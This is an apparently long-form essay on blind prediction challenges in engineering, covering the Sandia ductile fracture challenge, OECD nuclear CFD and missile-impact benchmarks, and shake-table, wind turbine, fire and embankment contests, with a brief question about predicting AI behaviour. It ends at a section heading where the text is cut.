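# How far expert predictions spread in blind engineering challenges, and what that implies for AI

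## How a blind prediction challenge works

A blind prediction challenge measures how well engineers can predict the outcome of a physical test. An organiser describes an experiment to several expert teams, who calculate what will happen and submit their predictions before seeing the measurements. The experiment might involve pulling a steel plate until it tears, pressing a foundation into sand, or bursting a pipe of hot pressurised water. The exercise is also a round robin, because every team works independently on the same problem. The organiser can therefore compare the predictions with the measured result and with one another.

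Most teams answer with a computer simulation. A finite-element simulation divides a solid object into thousands of small blocks and calculates how each block deforms and pushes on its neighbours as the load rises. For a liquid or gas, a fluid-dynamics simulation tracks the mass, momentum and energy that pass between small cells of space. The laws of mechanics provide only some of the equations, so the analyst has to supply the rest, most importantly a rule for how the particular material fails. The analyst sets the parameters of that rule using calibration data, which are measurements given to the teams for this purpose and usually taken on simple samples.

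### One challenge from start to finish

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory whose work includes nuclear weapons, ran a small challenge among its own staff and presented the results in 2011. The aim was to test how well its methods could predict the tearing of ductile metals, which stretch a good deal before they break. Boyce, Foulk and colleagues describe the challenge, which had four teams and three problems, in *Ductile failure X-prize*. The name comes from the X-Prize technology contests.

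The organisers first had to design a specimen nobody had seen before. Boyce, Clark and Carroll (2011), in *Challenges in Predicting and Observing Ductile Tearing*, list four requirements: no obvious or exact mathematical solution, a single repeatable outcome, a simple pull in one direction, and a shape that any workshop could make cheaply. Teams could have looked up the answer for a familiar shape, and without a repeatable outcome there would have been no reliable result to compare their predictions with. For the first problem, the organisers chose a stainless steel plate an eighth of an inch thick with a blunt, slanted notch. Each of those features rules out a textbook shortcut. Standard fracture theory assumes a sharp crack, the slant mixes pulling with shearing, and the plate's thickness falls between the ranges where the thin-sheet and thick-plate approximations apply.

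An independent moderator then issued the packet, which contained detailed engineering drawings, the specification of the steel and the quantities to predict. The first problem asked for the peak force before a crack started and the distance the loading points had moved by then. The second problem used an aluminium alloy and added the crack's route. Technicians would scribe lettered lines on the specimen, and the teams had to predict the order in which the crack would cross them and at what force. The third used thicker aluminium, with deep grooves on both sides to keep the crack straight, and asked for the crack's length and the stiffness of the specimen around it at four moments during the test. The teams could not run new experiments to set their parameters, and they had to share any material data they found in the literature.

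Each team worked alone until the due date. It could submit a range instead of a single number, and it could choose any method for setting the range. The drawings gave machining tolerances, the small errors in size that a workshop is allowed to make, which would have been an obvious starting point. Fang and Boyce (2011) note in *X-Prize* that no team used the tolerances.

Two laboratories tested six to eight specimens each of the first design. They deliberately used different loading rigs, one rigid and the other fully flexible, and their results still differed by less than 2%. The rest of the challenge depends on this agreement, because with a single test, a team that missed could always blame an odd specimen. Organisers cannot take repeatability for granted. Fang and Boyce report that another aluminium alloy, which they would have preferred to use, gave inconsistent results.

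The moderator then compared the predictions with the measurements. In the first problem, all four teams had predicted too low a force, although some got the displacement right. Two teams found reporting errors, such as giving the final force instead of the peak force, and their corrected answers were closer. In the second problem, one team had submitted two versions of its simulation, so there were five predicted crack routes. Four began at the line marked D. The fifth ran through A, B and C but never reached D, which the real cracks crossed. Every team was wrong by a factor of two or more at least once across the three problems.

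Boyce and colleagues mainly blamed the lack of a sound physical model of tearing, but they also found human error "surprisingly important". One simulation treated a loading pin as if it were welded to the specimen. Another submission confused the crack's total length with its latest increment. The score in this kind of challenge reflects every step from reading the question to filling in the form, so a low score does not by itself show which step went wrong. The study was also small, with only four teams, all from one employer. Boyce and colleagues ended by asking whether the other two US weapons laboratories, Livermore and Los Alamos, would do any better. They invited any research institution to join the next round, which became the first of the public Sandia Fracture Challenges of 2012 to 2016.

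### The basic measures, with invented numbers

Suppose five teams predict the force, in kilonewtons (kN), at which a crack will start. One kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms. A laboratory then tests three nominally identical specimens and measures 12.3, 12.5 and 12.7 kN, an average of 12.5 kN.

| Team | Prediction (kN) | Stated bounds (kN) | Do the bounds contain 12.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
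| A | 7 | 6 to 8 | No |
| B | 9 | 5 to 13 | Yes |
| C | 11 | 10 to 13 | Yes |
| D | 11 | 10.5 to 11.5 | No |
| E | 12 | 11.8 to 12.2 | No |

The *spread* is how far the predictions lie from one another. Here they range from 7 to 12 kN, with a standard deviation of 2 kN. *Test variability* is how far the measurements lie from one another. Their standard deviation is 0.2 kN, a tenth of that for the predictions. Dividing each standard deviation by the corresponding mean gives the coefficient of variation, which is 20% for the predictions and 1.6% for the tests. Because it has no units, it can be used to compare spreads when one quantity of interest is a force and another a distance.

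*Shared bias* is the distance between the average prediction and the measured result. The five predictions average 10 kN, which is 2.5 kN too low. If all five teams had predicted 10 kN, the spread would have been zero, but the shared bias would still have been 2.5 kN.

*Stated bounds* are the lower and upper limits that a team gives with its prediction. *Coverage* is the share of these bounds that contain the measured result, which here is two out of five, or 40%. Team E made the best prediction, but its bounds missed the result because the team claimed far more precision than it had. Team B's bounds contained the result even though its prediction was well off, because they were very wide. Bounds that wide would be of little help to anyone designing a part.

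### Why the result has to stay hidden

An engineer who already has the measurements can nearly always produce a simulation that matches them. Boyce and colleagues show that predictions in the first Sandia problem shifted with single modelling decisions, such as whether an exponent in the damage law was 5 or 7, whether the metal failed at a critical stress or a critical strain, and whether the analyst used a fine mesh with in-house material data or a coarse mesh with handbook data. Either choice could be reasonably defended in each case. An analyst who had seen the test result could have picked whichever option came closer to it and then sincerely explained why that option was right. The match would then be weak evidence of how well the model will predict the next specimen, because the analyst had already used the result to choose the model.

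Philosophers of science disagree about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory came first. Some think the order makes no difference. Others think it matters whether someone built the theory to fit the evidence. Engineers running a challenge can mostly ignore this dispute, because both sides have reason to want sealed predictions. An outsider cannot inspect all the small choices inside a simulation, and a sealed prediction guarantees that none of them was influenced by the measured result.

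Soil engineers had a vocabulary for this long before the Sandia study. T. W. Lambe gave the 1973 Rankine Lecture, which the British Geotechnical Association lists under the title "Predictions in soil engineering", and in it he sorted predictions by when the engineer makes them and by what the engineer knows at the time. The geotechnical engineer Morgenstern reproduces the scheme in a lecture of his own. In the form now common in textbooks it has five classes:

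| Class | When the engineer makes the prediction | Are results known? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Before the event | No |
| B | During the event | No |
| B1 | During the event | Yes |
| C | After the event | No |
| C1 | After the event | Yes |

The "event" might be building an embankment, and the result might be how far the ground sinks under it. Classes B1 and C1 have legitimate uses, though they don't test foresight. Engineers on a building site compare early measurements with their design assumptions and change the design if necessary, and after a landslide they calculate backwards to find how strong the soil must have been. Under Lambe's scheme, the two Sandia teams' corrected answers also belong in C1, even if the corrections were fair, because a team whose error had brought its answer closer to the measurement would have had much less reason to look for errors.

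A class C prediction can be as blind as a class A one if the results are kept from the predictors, and nuclear engineers have relied on this. Their International Standard Problems began in the same year as Lambe's lecture. In the first, six American institutions calculated how a four-metre pipe of hot pressurised water would empty after a glass disc burst. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI International Standard Problems (ISP)* (2000) counts 47 such exercises in a little over 25 years. The series continues, and the agency's *Progress in NEA working group analysis of experiment on multiple steam generator* (2025) reports on a meeting about number 52.

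The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI International Standard Problem Procedures* (2004) divides these exercises into two kinds. In an "open" problem, participants have the experimental results before they calculate. In a "blind" problem, which the agency recommends wherever possible, the organisers withhold the results until participants have submitted their calculations. Large test rigs seldom run exactly as planned, a difficulty that tests on a steel plate mostly avoid. A team that simulates the planned starting pressure may predict the wrong result only because the actual pressure was different. The agency therefore suggests giving participants the planned conditions first, so that they can build and check their models, and the measured starting conditions later, while still withholding the results.

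The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency has reason to be strict about the packet. In the third exercise, in 1976, fourteen institutions from fourteen countries produced widely divergent results and could not agree on what to conclude. The agency lists confusion about the experiment's correct initial conditions as one of the causes, so some of the spread came from teams solving different problems. Under the 2004 rules, the host must supply exact drawings with "no assumptions on what is important" and answer every question in writing, with copies to all participants.

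Many exercises have both an open and a blind phase. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Progress in the ASNR COAL reflooding experiments* (2025) describes a current one, which deals with pouring water back over overheated reactor fuel. Participants first simulated experiments on undamaged fuel rods in an open phase, then experiments on swollen, deformed rods in a blind phase. An open phase lets teams find their blunders and set their parameters on a known case, so the blind phase comes closer to testing the physics. However, the blind result then describes teams that have practised on a similar problem.

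In a single-blind exercise, the predictors do not know the measurements. In a double-blind exercise, the people running the experiment do not know the predictions either. That matters whenever the laboratory has to use judgement, for instance in deciding when a faint dark mark on the metal counts as a crack. Sandia's 2011 study was double-blind, and its organisers delayed the experiments until they had issued the problems, so nobody knew the answer at that point.

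Engineers do not use the term "blind" quite uniformly. Bosiljevac, Kramer and Laing (2014), in *2014 WSEAT X-Prize*, call a later Sandia exercise double-blind and stress that the modelling teams could not see one another's predictions. This is a separate safeguard, and it may be the more important one for studying spread. Teams that can see each other's predictions tend to reconsider outlying ones, which narrows the spread whether or not the predictions become more accurate.

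Experts also predict how AI systems will behave, often in conditions outside the range anyone has observed, and there may be no laboratory result to compare those predictions with. If competent teams can miss by a factor of two on a notched metal plate, how much confidence do predictions about AI deserve?

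## Blind benchmarks in nuclear safety

Sandia's organisers could settle a disagreement by pulling more steel plates apart, but engineers who assess nuclear reactor safety usually can't stage the accidents they study. They can't melt the core of a working power station to find out where hydrogen collects, or crash an airliner into one to test its walls. Laboratories instead rebuild part of the plant, often at a smaller size and with safer substances, and reproduce one part of the accident. Engineers then rely on computer simulations to predict from those results what would happen in a real power station.

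A blind benchmark tests those simulations on the rig because nobody can test them on the plant. A team that does badly there has little claim to be trusted about the real accident. Even a team that does well could still get the accident wrong, because the plant is larger and the accident messier, which makes it harder to predict.

In 2009 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency launched a series of benchmarks for computational fluid dynamics (CFD). A group within the agency encourages laboratories to release test data, and a committee turns each experiment into a benchmark problem. The first exercise dealt with hot and cold water meeting in a pipe, the second with water flowing through a bundle of fuel rods, and the third with gas in a containment vessel. In the fourth, based on the GEMIX experiment, teams also submitted uncertainty bands (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2021). Later exercises have covered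 mixing in a reactor's cold leg, the pipe that returns cooled water to the reactor vessel, and structures that vibrate in a flow. Another of the agency's working groups, which deals with concrete, ran a benchmark on walls under impact.

### Hot and cold water in a T-junction

Where a pipe of hot water joins a pipe of cold water, swirls of hot and cold water pass the wall in turn before the streams blend. The metal repeatedly expands and contracts, and the stress can eventually crack it. *A CFD Benchmarking Exercise Based on Flow Mixing in a T-Junction* (Smith, Mahaffy and Angele, 2011) cites a failure of this kind at the French reactor Civaux-1 in 1998. Most of the danger comes from fluctuations of up to several cycles per second (hertz, or Hz), because metal takes time to warm up and faster fluctuations hardly penetrate it. To predict how long a pipe will last, an engineer therefore needs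 the size and frequency of the temperature swings as well as the average temperature.

The Swedish power company Vattenfall ran the experiment at half scale in 2008. Cold water at 19°C flowed along a horizontal Plexiglas pipe 14 centimetres across, and water at 36°C came down into it from a branch pipe 10 centimetres across. The experimenters measured velocities with lasers while both streams were cold, because temperature differences would have distorted the light. They then repeated the run with hot water in the branch and recorded temperatures one millimetre from the wall at seven distances downstream. They estimated the uncertainty at 0.5°C for the average temperatures and about 8% for most of the fluctuations.

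The organisers gave the teams the dimensions of the rig, the flow rates, the inlet temperatures and the velocities measured just upstream of the junction, but withheld all the downstream measurements. They circulated a draft of the problem so that participants could point out errors and ambiguities, then gave them nine and a half months for the calculations. They offered no advice on how to simulate the flow, accepted one submission per participant and allowed no withdrawals after the deadline.

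About 750 people received the invitation, 65 registered and 29 submitted results, so more than half of those who registered submitted nothing. The calculations took a lot of computer time, so the teams that dropped out may have been the ones with less of it. If so, the published results make the field look somewhat better than it is.

Each team's main choice was how to model turbulence. Turbulent water contains eddies of many sizes, and following all of them would have taken far more computing power than the teams had. An averaged model calculates a smoothed flow and represents the eddies by the extra mixing they cause. A large-eddy simulation calculates the big eddies as they move and uses a formula only for those too small for its grid cells to capture. Nineteen teams chose large-eddy simulation, three chose a hybrid and the rest used averaged models. The teams used between 280,000 and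 70.5 million cells.

For each measured profile, such as the velocity at a series of points across the pipe, the organisers calculated the average distance between prediction and measurement:

M = (|C₁ − D₁| + |C₂ − D₂| + … + |C_N − D_N|) / N

Here C and D are the calculated and measured values at a point, and N is the number of points. The organisers ranked the submissions by M on every profile and added up each team's ranks separately for velocity and temperature. Ranks make it easy to combine many profiles, but they discard the size of the errors, so a team in tenth place might have been almost as accurate as the winner or much less accurate.

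The organisers also compared the frequency of the swings. The measurements had a peak near 3.5 Hz, well inside the dangerous range, and the organisers counted how often each simulation had a peak at the same frequency. Only three of the temperature records showed the peak clearly, compared with more than thirty of the velocity records. The table gives the results for seven of the submissions.

| Submission | Velocity rank (of 27) | Temperature rank (of 28) | Matches with the velocity peak |
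|---|---|---|---|
| Large-eddy, 70.5 million cells | 1 | 8 (tied) | 23 |
| Large-eddy, 5.8 million cells | 4 | 4 | 27 |
| Large-eddy, 21 million cells | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Large-eddy, 0.97 million cells | 8 | 27 | 5 or fewer |
| Averaged, altered constant, 11 million cells | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Averaged, SAS-SST variant, 5 million cells | 23 | 18 | 5 or fewer |
| Averaged, k-epsilon variant, 0.89 million cells | 26 | 28 | 5 or fewer |

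Large-eddy simulations took the first nine places for both velocity and temperature. Höhne (2011), in *Scale Resolved Simulations of the OECD/NEA−Vattenfall T-Junction Benchmark*, also found that averaged models failed to predict realistic mixing, while large-eddy simulation did fairly well. The best averaged model came tenth in both rankings, though close to the junction it matched the measured velocity fluctuations within experimental uncertainty. Its team had changed a standard constant and used far more cells than such models normally need. Submissions with the SAS-SST variant took four of the last five places for velocity.

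Choosing the better method did not guarantee a good answer. One team using large-eddy simulation ranked eighth for velocity but second to last for temperature. Temperature causes the pipe to crack, so anyone who had checked that team's work against velocity measurements alone would have had misplaced confidence in the predictions that mattered for safety.

Obabko, Fischer and colleagues (2011) report in *CFD Validation in OECD/NEA T-Junction Benchmark* that they ran the best temperature submission at a Reynolds number of 40,000 in both inlet pipes. In the experiment, it was about 80,000 in one pipe and 100,000 in the other. The Reynolds number compares a fluid's momentum with its viscosity, so the team had in effect simulated thicker water than Vattenfall used. The submission's good rank could mean that the mixing hardly changes over that range, or that two errors partly cancelled.

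The frequency prediction may not have been fully blind. Researchers had already reported peaks of 3, 4 and 6 Hz from the same rig when the main flow was one, two and four times the branch flow. The benchmark used a ratio of 1.5, so a participant who knew those results could have guessed 3.5 Hz by interpolating, without running a simulation.

### A gas layer in a containment vessel

The containment is the thick, sealed building around a reactor. If the fuel overheats badly, it can generate hydrogen, which is light enough to gather in a layer under the dome. An explosion there could break the building open and release radioactive material. Safety engineers therefore want to know how quickly a jet of gas or steam from below will wear away this layer.

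The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Nuclear Energy Agency–Paul Scherrer Institut Computational Fluid Dynamics Benchmark Exercise* (2016) describes the agency's third CFD benchmark. The Paul Scherrer Institute ran a new test for it in February and March 2013 at PANDA, the institute's large test facility in Switzerland. The experimenters used helium instead of hydrogen, which removed the danger of an explosion. They also used air instead of steam, which prevented condensation that would have made the measurements much harder to compare with a simulation.

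*Erosion of a Confined Stratified Layer by a Vertical Jet*, by Kelm, Kapulla and Allelein, describes a vessel eight metres high and four metres across. A layer of mixed helium and air filled the space above six metres. It was about a third less dense than the plain air below five metres, and the gas changed gradually in between. A jet of air and helium left a narrow tube three metres above the floor at about 4.7 metres per second and struck the layer from below. Instruments tracked the helium concentration at up to 26 points, and a camera system mapped the velocities where the jet met the layer.

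*Synthesis of the OECD/NEA-PSI CFD benchmark exercise* (Andreani, Badillo and Kapulla, 2016) reports a large spread among the blind calculations that nineteen participants submitted. Very few simulations predicted the most important variables accurately, and even those did not predict velocity accurately. In ranking the simulations, the organisers gave most weight to the erosion of the layer over time. They deliberately left each participant to explain its own errors, so the synthesis does not establish what caused the disagreement.

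Kelm and colleagues examined one of the blind submissions in detail. It had predicted the progress of the erosion well but had the wrong velocity profile for the eroding jet. They suspected that errors in different parts of the model had offset one another. This is worrying because the errors might no longer offset one another if the vessel size or jet speed changed, and they intended to use the same method for full-size containments.

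Their later analysis also shows that a routine check can reveal little. Before submitting, the team had tried a mesh eight times coarser and found that the helium concentrations hardly changed, which normally counts in a simulation's favour. But small changes in the turbulence model and its constants altered the results significantly. In the later analysis, the team switched to another standard model and doubled the turbulence it assumed at the inlet, from 5% to 10%. Some of the error may have come from the problem packet. When the team simulated the whole injection pipe as specified, the jet came out about 10% faster than in separate measurements of the nozzle. An error in the packet would have pushed every participant's results in the same direction, adding to the shared bias but not to the spread.

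A later exercise in the same facility tested whether different choices of model explained the spread. Andreani, Gaikwad and colleagues, in *Synthesis of a CFD Benchmark Exercise Based on a Test*, describe an experiment in which a jet of real steam hit a small plate before reaching the helium layer. The organisers asked each participant for two blind predictions. One had to use a "common model", with the same turbulence model and simplified starting conditions for everybody. For the other, participants could use whatever they thought best.

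Predictions of the erosion times varied widely in both sets. The organisers had not expected this with the common model, but using the same physics was not enough to make the predictions agree closely. The participants used several computer codes, so the spread was not purely a user effect, which is the difference in results when different people apply the same code to the same problem.

The common model also left out heat radiation. The later analysis found that radiation from and within the steam strongly affected the results. So even if the common-model predictions had agreed perfectly, they would all have left out an important process.

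At the start, helium made up about 22% of the gas at the top of the vessel, and the jet mixed the gas completely within 600 seconds. The measured times were a little uncertain because they depended on how the organisers defined the disappearance of the helium-rich layer. They counted it as gone from a given height when the temperature there passed 120°C. Another reasonable definition would have moved the time by up to 50 seconds at the highest point, so a prediction that was off by 50 seconds there was not clearly wrong.

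After the blind phase, the organisers released velocity maps from similar tests without the helium layer, and participants rebuilt their models in steps. Some improved, but others still had large discrepancies that were hard to trace to a particular part of the physics or to a coarse mesh. Time and money limited what participants could try, and only a few could compare more than two meshes. An analyst working on a real containment would face tighter limits because it is much larger.

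### Missiles striking concrete walls

In nuclear safety, a "missile" is any object that might fly into the plant, such as part of a crashing aircraft. For its IRIS_2010 benchmark, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency asked teams to predict what a missile does to a reinforced concrete wall. By its count, 28 teams from 20 organisations in 11 countries took part.

The teams first received the results of a German test from the 1980s as calibration data. *IRIS_2010* (Orbovic, Benboudjema and colleagues, 2011) describes the test, in which a 1,016-kilogram missile hit a wall 70 centimetres thick at 248 metres per second, crumpled and bounced off. Although they had the results, the 26 teams that simulated this test calculated maximum deflections with a coefficient of variation above 100%. Some also got the missile's momentum wrong, which is harder to excuse because momentum is just mass times speed, here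 about 252 kilonewton-seconds.

In the blind test, a Finnish laboratory fired a hard missile at each of three nominally identical slabs at about 135 metres per second. The slabs were thinner, at 25 centimetres, and the missile went through all three. It came out at 33.8, 45.8 and 35.8 metres per second, a coefficient of variation of about 17%. Some of that variation has a physical cause, since the missile came out fastest from the slab with the weakest concrete.

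Of the 24 teams that made blind predictions, only seven predicted that the missile would go through. Four came within 20% of the measured exit speed. That was a tight margin, since one of the three real missiles left 19% faster than their average.

Judging the predictions by exit speed makes the teams look somewhat worse than they were. A missile that enters at 135 metres per second and leaves at 38 has kept only about 8% of its kinetic energy, so a simulation that overestimated by a tenth how much energy the slab could absorb would have stopped the missile. The tests also look more repeatable when measured by energy, because the three slabs absorbed between 88% and 94% of it. But this cannot account for the whole result, because the same teams had disagreed wildly about the German wall, where the missile bounced off and no such threshold was involved.

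Orbovic and colleagues give a more specific reason, which is that in many simulations the missile could not get through because crushed concrete stayed in its path. The analyst has to specify when the software deletes a destroyed block, a procedure called erosion. One widely used program offers 14 criteria for this, none of which corresponds directly to the way concrete breaks under impact. When a simulated missile stopped, someone still had to judge whether the slab had resisted it or the simulation had failed to remove the crushed concrete.

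The German missile had bounced off, so the calibration data could not test how well a model predicted perforation. Most teams used the same concrete model for both the rebound and the perforation. The organisers concluded that the two events involve different physics and need different numerical approaches.

In 2012, 25 teams, most of them from the first round, recalculated the Finnish tests with the results known. The tests included one in which a soft missile bent a slab without piercing it. Orbovic, Tarallo and colleagues (2013), in *IRIS_2012 Benchmark*, compare the two rounds:

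| Measure | Blind, 2010 | Results known, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation, largest deflection of the bent slab | 97% | 33% |
| Coefficient of variation, deflection left after the impact | 132% | 75% |
| Teams close to the measured largest deflection | 2 | 12 |
| Teams whose missile went through the pierced slab | 8 of 21 | 15 of 18 |

The count for the blind round differs slightly from the seven out of 24 in the earlier paper, but in both counts most teams missed the perforation. By 2012 most of them reproduced it.

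It is unclear how much of the improvement was real learning. The teams had new information, including a single agreed set of concrete properties and tests on concrete under high pressure from all sides. But some participants thought those slow pressure tests were unsuitable for a sudden impact, or could not use them to set the parameters of commercial software. Most teams did not say what had improved their results, though they seem to have changed the rules for how concrete behaves and left their geometry and meshes largely alone. Orbovic and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the results helped participants tune their models, and that quite different programs could be tuned to similar answers. The 2012 agreement is therefore poor evidence of how the same teams would do on a new wall. Even on the easiest quantity, 33% of disagreement remained two years after everyone could look up the answer.

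### Which quantities gave the most trouble

In the fluid benchmarks, what teams could predict depended on the flow as well as on the quantity. The best teams in the T-junction benchmark predicted average velocities within the experimental uncertainty, but in PANDA, even the few teams that predicted the erosion correctly had trouble with velocity. Success at predicting velocity in one rig is therefore weak evidence that teams can predict it in another.

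In the concrete tests, teams could reproduce the largest deflection of a bent slab comparatively easily once they had the results. A handful of teams also tried deliberately simple models, one of which fitted in a spreadsheet, and these matched the largest deflection about as well as the full simulations did. The deflection left after the impact, the slab's vibrations and how quickly they died away were much harder to reproduce. All three depend on how the impact damaged the concrete, and a model adjusted to give the right maximum deflection often got them wrong.

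For the German test, Orbovic and colleagues compared each team's error over the whole course of the wall's movement with its errors on the largest and permanent deflections. Teams that came close on the permanent deflection, which was harder to predict, also had small errors overall. This was not always true of teams that came close on the largest deflection.

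## Blind contests on buildings, soils, fires and wind turbines

Tearing metal and missile strikes are unusual problems, so wide disagreement about them might not be typical. If competent teams also disagree widely about routine design problems, such as concrete columns, apartment fires and wind turbines, the cause is unlikely to be specific to fracture or reactors.

### A bridge column on a shake table

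In September 2010, researchers at the University of California, San Diego damaged a full-size concrete bridge column in stages on a shake table, a large platform that moves like the ground in an earthquake. *A Full-Scale, Single-Column Bridge Bent Tested by Shake-Table Excitation* (Schoettler, Restrepo and colleagues, 2012) describes this as the first full-scale shake-table test of a bridge column designed to current US earthquake rules. The column was 1.2 metres in diameter and about 7.3 metres tall, and it carried a 230-tonne concrete block in place of a bridge deck.

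The Pacific Earthquake Engineering Research Center (PEER) and NEES, a network of American earthquake laboratories, ran a blind contest on the test. *Blind Prediction of a Full-Scale RC Bridge Column Tested Under Dynamic Conditions* (Bianchi, Sousa and Pinho, 2011), a paper by one of the competing teams, reports that the organisers supplied construction details, material properties and the motions of the table. The researchers settled those motions only during the testing, so the organisers sent out the recorded motions afterwards and the teams recalculated. The predictions are class C in Lambe's scheme because the teams submitted them after the test, but they were still blind because the teams had not yet seen how the column responded.

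This packet removed two of the largest uncertainties in earthquake engineering. The contestants had a recording of the shaking, which a designer never knows in advance when designing a bridge. They also had measured material strengths, which mattered a great deal because the design called for 28-megapascal concrete but the concrete in the finished column reached 41 megapascals. The steel was about a quarter stronger than specified.

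The column went through six earthquake recordings in a row. Guner's *Numerical Modeling of the Shaking Table Tests of a Bridge Column* gives their peak accelerations as 0.20 to 0.53 g. The researchers scaled each recording to a target "ductility", the ratio of the column's movement to the movement at which its steel starts to stretch permanently. The targets were 1, 2, 4, 2, 8 and 4. The fourth recording repeated the second, and the sixth repeated the third.

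Segura and Sattar (2020), in *Uncertainty in the Seismic Response of Reinforced Concrete Structures*, compare 42 participants' predictions with the measured drift (the sideways movement at the top of the column divided by its height). The average prediction was too low for every ground motion, by amounts ranging from 6% for the first to 33% for the sixth. Underestimating drift is dangerous because an engineer who expects too little movement may leave too little room for it.

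The sixth motion produced the largest shared bias even though its target was only half that of the fifth, so strong shaking alone can't explain the error. By then the column had been through the worst motion of the series. Bianchi and colleagues simulated all six motions as one continuous record, with ten quiet seconds between motions. Any team that did this would have started the sixth motion with the damage its own simulation had calculated for the first five, so an error in the fifth would have carried over.

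Segura and Sattar also report a relatively large spread, especially for the third, fifth and sixth motions, the three with the highest targets. They judge this from plots of the drift itself, and larger drifts can have a larger spread even if the teams disagree by the same percentage. The plots therefore show that the teams disagreed substantially, but they are weaker evidence that the percentage disagreement grew as the shaking got worse.

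The researchers tested only one column, so the spread of the predictions can't be compared with measured variation between tests. Segura and Sattar provide a partial substitute by simulating the column a hundred times under the same artificial earthquake, which grew steadily stronger. They varied only the properties of the steel and concrete, which they drew from more than 80,000 tests on steel bars and 88 on concrete cylinders. At a given moment in the shaking, the coefficient of variation of the drift was 2.5% to 8% at first and about 16% after the columns had started to lose strength. At a given intensity of shaking, it reached 20% before the columns started to lose strength and more than 30% afterward.

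Two columns built from the same drawings might therefore respond quite differently near failure. But the contestants knew this column's measured strengths, so this variation should have affected their predictions much less than it affected the hundred simulated versions.

Good predictions were possible with modest tools. Bianchi and colleagues used a free program and represented the column as a line of eight elements. Their results matched the measurements "relatively well" for the four motions they show, though entrants who do well are more likely to publish. Careful modelling did not guarantee an accurate prediction. Segura and Sattar later built a model from the measured properties without adjusting it to fit the result, and its peak drift was off by 3% to 29%, depending on the motion.

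### Other shake-table contests

An earlier contest, in 2006, used the San Diego table to shake a full-scale slice of a seven-storey concrete building. In *Quantification of Modeling Uncertainties Based on the Blind Prediction Contest Submissions*, Sattar, Liel and Martinelli analyse the entries of 21 groups of practising engineers, researchers and undergraduates. The predictions included how far each floor would move sideways relative to the floor below, as a share of the storey's height.

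Sattar and colleagues first removed five of the 21 groups because they suspected serious modelling errors. Those five groups' average predictions for one of the earthquakes were at least ten times too large or too small. Removing them is reasonable in a study of how sound models differ, but it makes the remaining spread a poor guide to what a client can expect from hiring a single team, because the client would have only one prediction and no measurement to check it against.

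The remaining groups still disagreed widely. In the first and mildest earthquake, the top storey's measured drift was 0.3%, and the seven groups of practitioners whose results appear in the paper predicted from 0.1% to 1.2%. Across all the remaining groups, the standard deviation of the predictions was about as large as their median where the measured drift was 0.3%, but only about 44% of the median where it was 2.2%. The relative spread was therefore widest for the gentlest response, the opposite of what one might expect.

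The shared bias, by contrast, was smallest for the smallest drifts, where the median prediction was about 7% too low. For all the larger drifts, it was between 24% and 35% too low. Sattar and colleagues say that the bias grows with the drift, which is broadly true in absolute terms, but as a percentage it jumps once and then stays roughly level.

One contest asked teams to predict how a concrete two-column bridge bent, a frame that supports a bridge deck, would respond to earthquake loading. Its organisers found that the spread of predictions was generally not large and that teams predicted forces better than displacements. Blind contests like these therefore don't always produce wide disagreement, though they often do.

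Some structures respond so erratically that a single test would make a poor contest. An earthquake can tip an unanchored column from edge to edge, and a tiny difference at the start can greatly change how it moves afterwards. *Blind Prediction Contest on the Shake Table Tests* (Vassiliou, Broccardo and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest on such a structure, a "rocking podium" made of an aluminium slab resting on four steel tubes, each a metre tall and free to rock and wobble. The organisers shook it with 200 artificial earthquakes, half modelled on a 1940 recording from El Centro in California and half on a stronger one from the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan.

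The thirteen teams predicted the distribution of the slab's peak movement across each set of 100 earthquakes, rather than its movement in any particular one. The organisers had found this distribution to be statistically stable. They scored each team by the largest gap between its predicted distribution and the measured one. If a team predicted that 80% of the earthquakes would move the slab by less than five centimetres, and the true share was 30%, the gap at five centimetres would be 0.5. Scores range from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for a prediction that doesn't overlap with the measurements at all.

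Averaged over the two sets of earthquakes, the thirteen teams' gaps ranged from 0.19 to 0.99, and seven teams had gaps of 0.48 or more. *Shake table testing of a rocking podium* (Vassiliou, Broccardo and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the contestants predicted the distribution "relatively well". That description is generous for the whole field but fits the leading teams much better, especially on the stronger earthquakes. Five teams had gaps of 0.16 or less on that set, while the best gap on the weaker set was 0.25.

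The organisers infer that models predict large rocking movements better than small ones, and so expect the models to predict well when a structure will topple. The first claim rests on only two sets of earthquakes, and the second goes beyond what the teams had to predict. Success on one set was also a poor guide to success on the other. The team that came first on the weaker earthquakes, with a gap of 0.25, came eleventh on the stronger ones, with a gap of 0.71.

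### Wind, fire and soft ground

The wind turbine contest is the clearest evidence that expert predictions can differ widely even when nothing breaks. In 2000 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) put a two-bladed turbine, ten metres across, into a NASA wind tunnel. The tunnel supplied a steady, known wind, so modellers couldn't attribute their errors to gusts that the instruments missed, as they could outdoors. *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel* (Simms et al., 2001) compares the measurements with blind predictions from 19 modelling tools.

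The easiest case was a moderate wind blowing straight at the turbine, with air flowing smoothly over the blades. Even then, predictions of the turbine's power ranged from 25% to 175% of the measured value, and predictions of the force bending the blades ranged from 85% to 150%. In stronger winds the blades stalled, meaning that the air separated from their surface and they lost lift. The range for power widened to between 30% and 275%, while the range for the bending force moved down to between 60% and 125% but stayed the same width.

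In a fire, unlike in the turbine, heat from one burning object ignites the next, which releases more heat, so an early error about a sofa can determine when the whole room is predicted to catch fire. *Round-robin study of a priori modelling predictions of the Dalmarnock Fire Test One* (Rein et al., 2009) describes a 2006 experiment in a furnished flat in a Glasgow tower block. Seven teams simulated the fire beforehand from the same detailed description. Their predictions differed widely from one another and from the measurements, and the teams were generally poor at predicting how the fire would grow.

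Soil engineers have run prediction exercises on embankments since at least 1974, when MIT held one, and more recently on liquefaction, in which shaking makes wet sand behave like a liquid. Researchers built a trial embankment on soft clay at Ballina in Australia and invited predictions, which Kelly and colleagues (2018) review in *Outcomes of the Newcastle symposium for the prediction of embankment behaviour on soft soil*. The 28 entries were generally more accurate about how far the ground would sink than about how far it would move sideways or how the water pressure in the clay would change.

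### Newer contests

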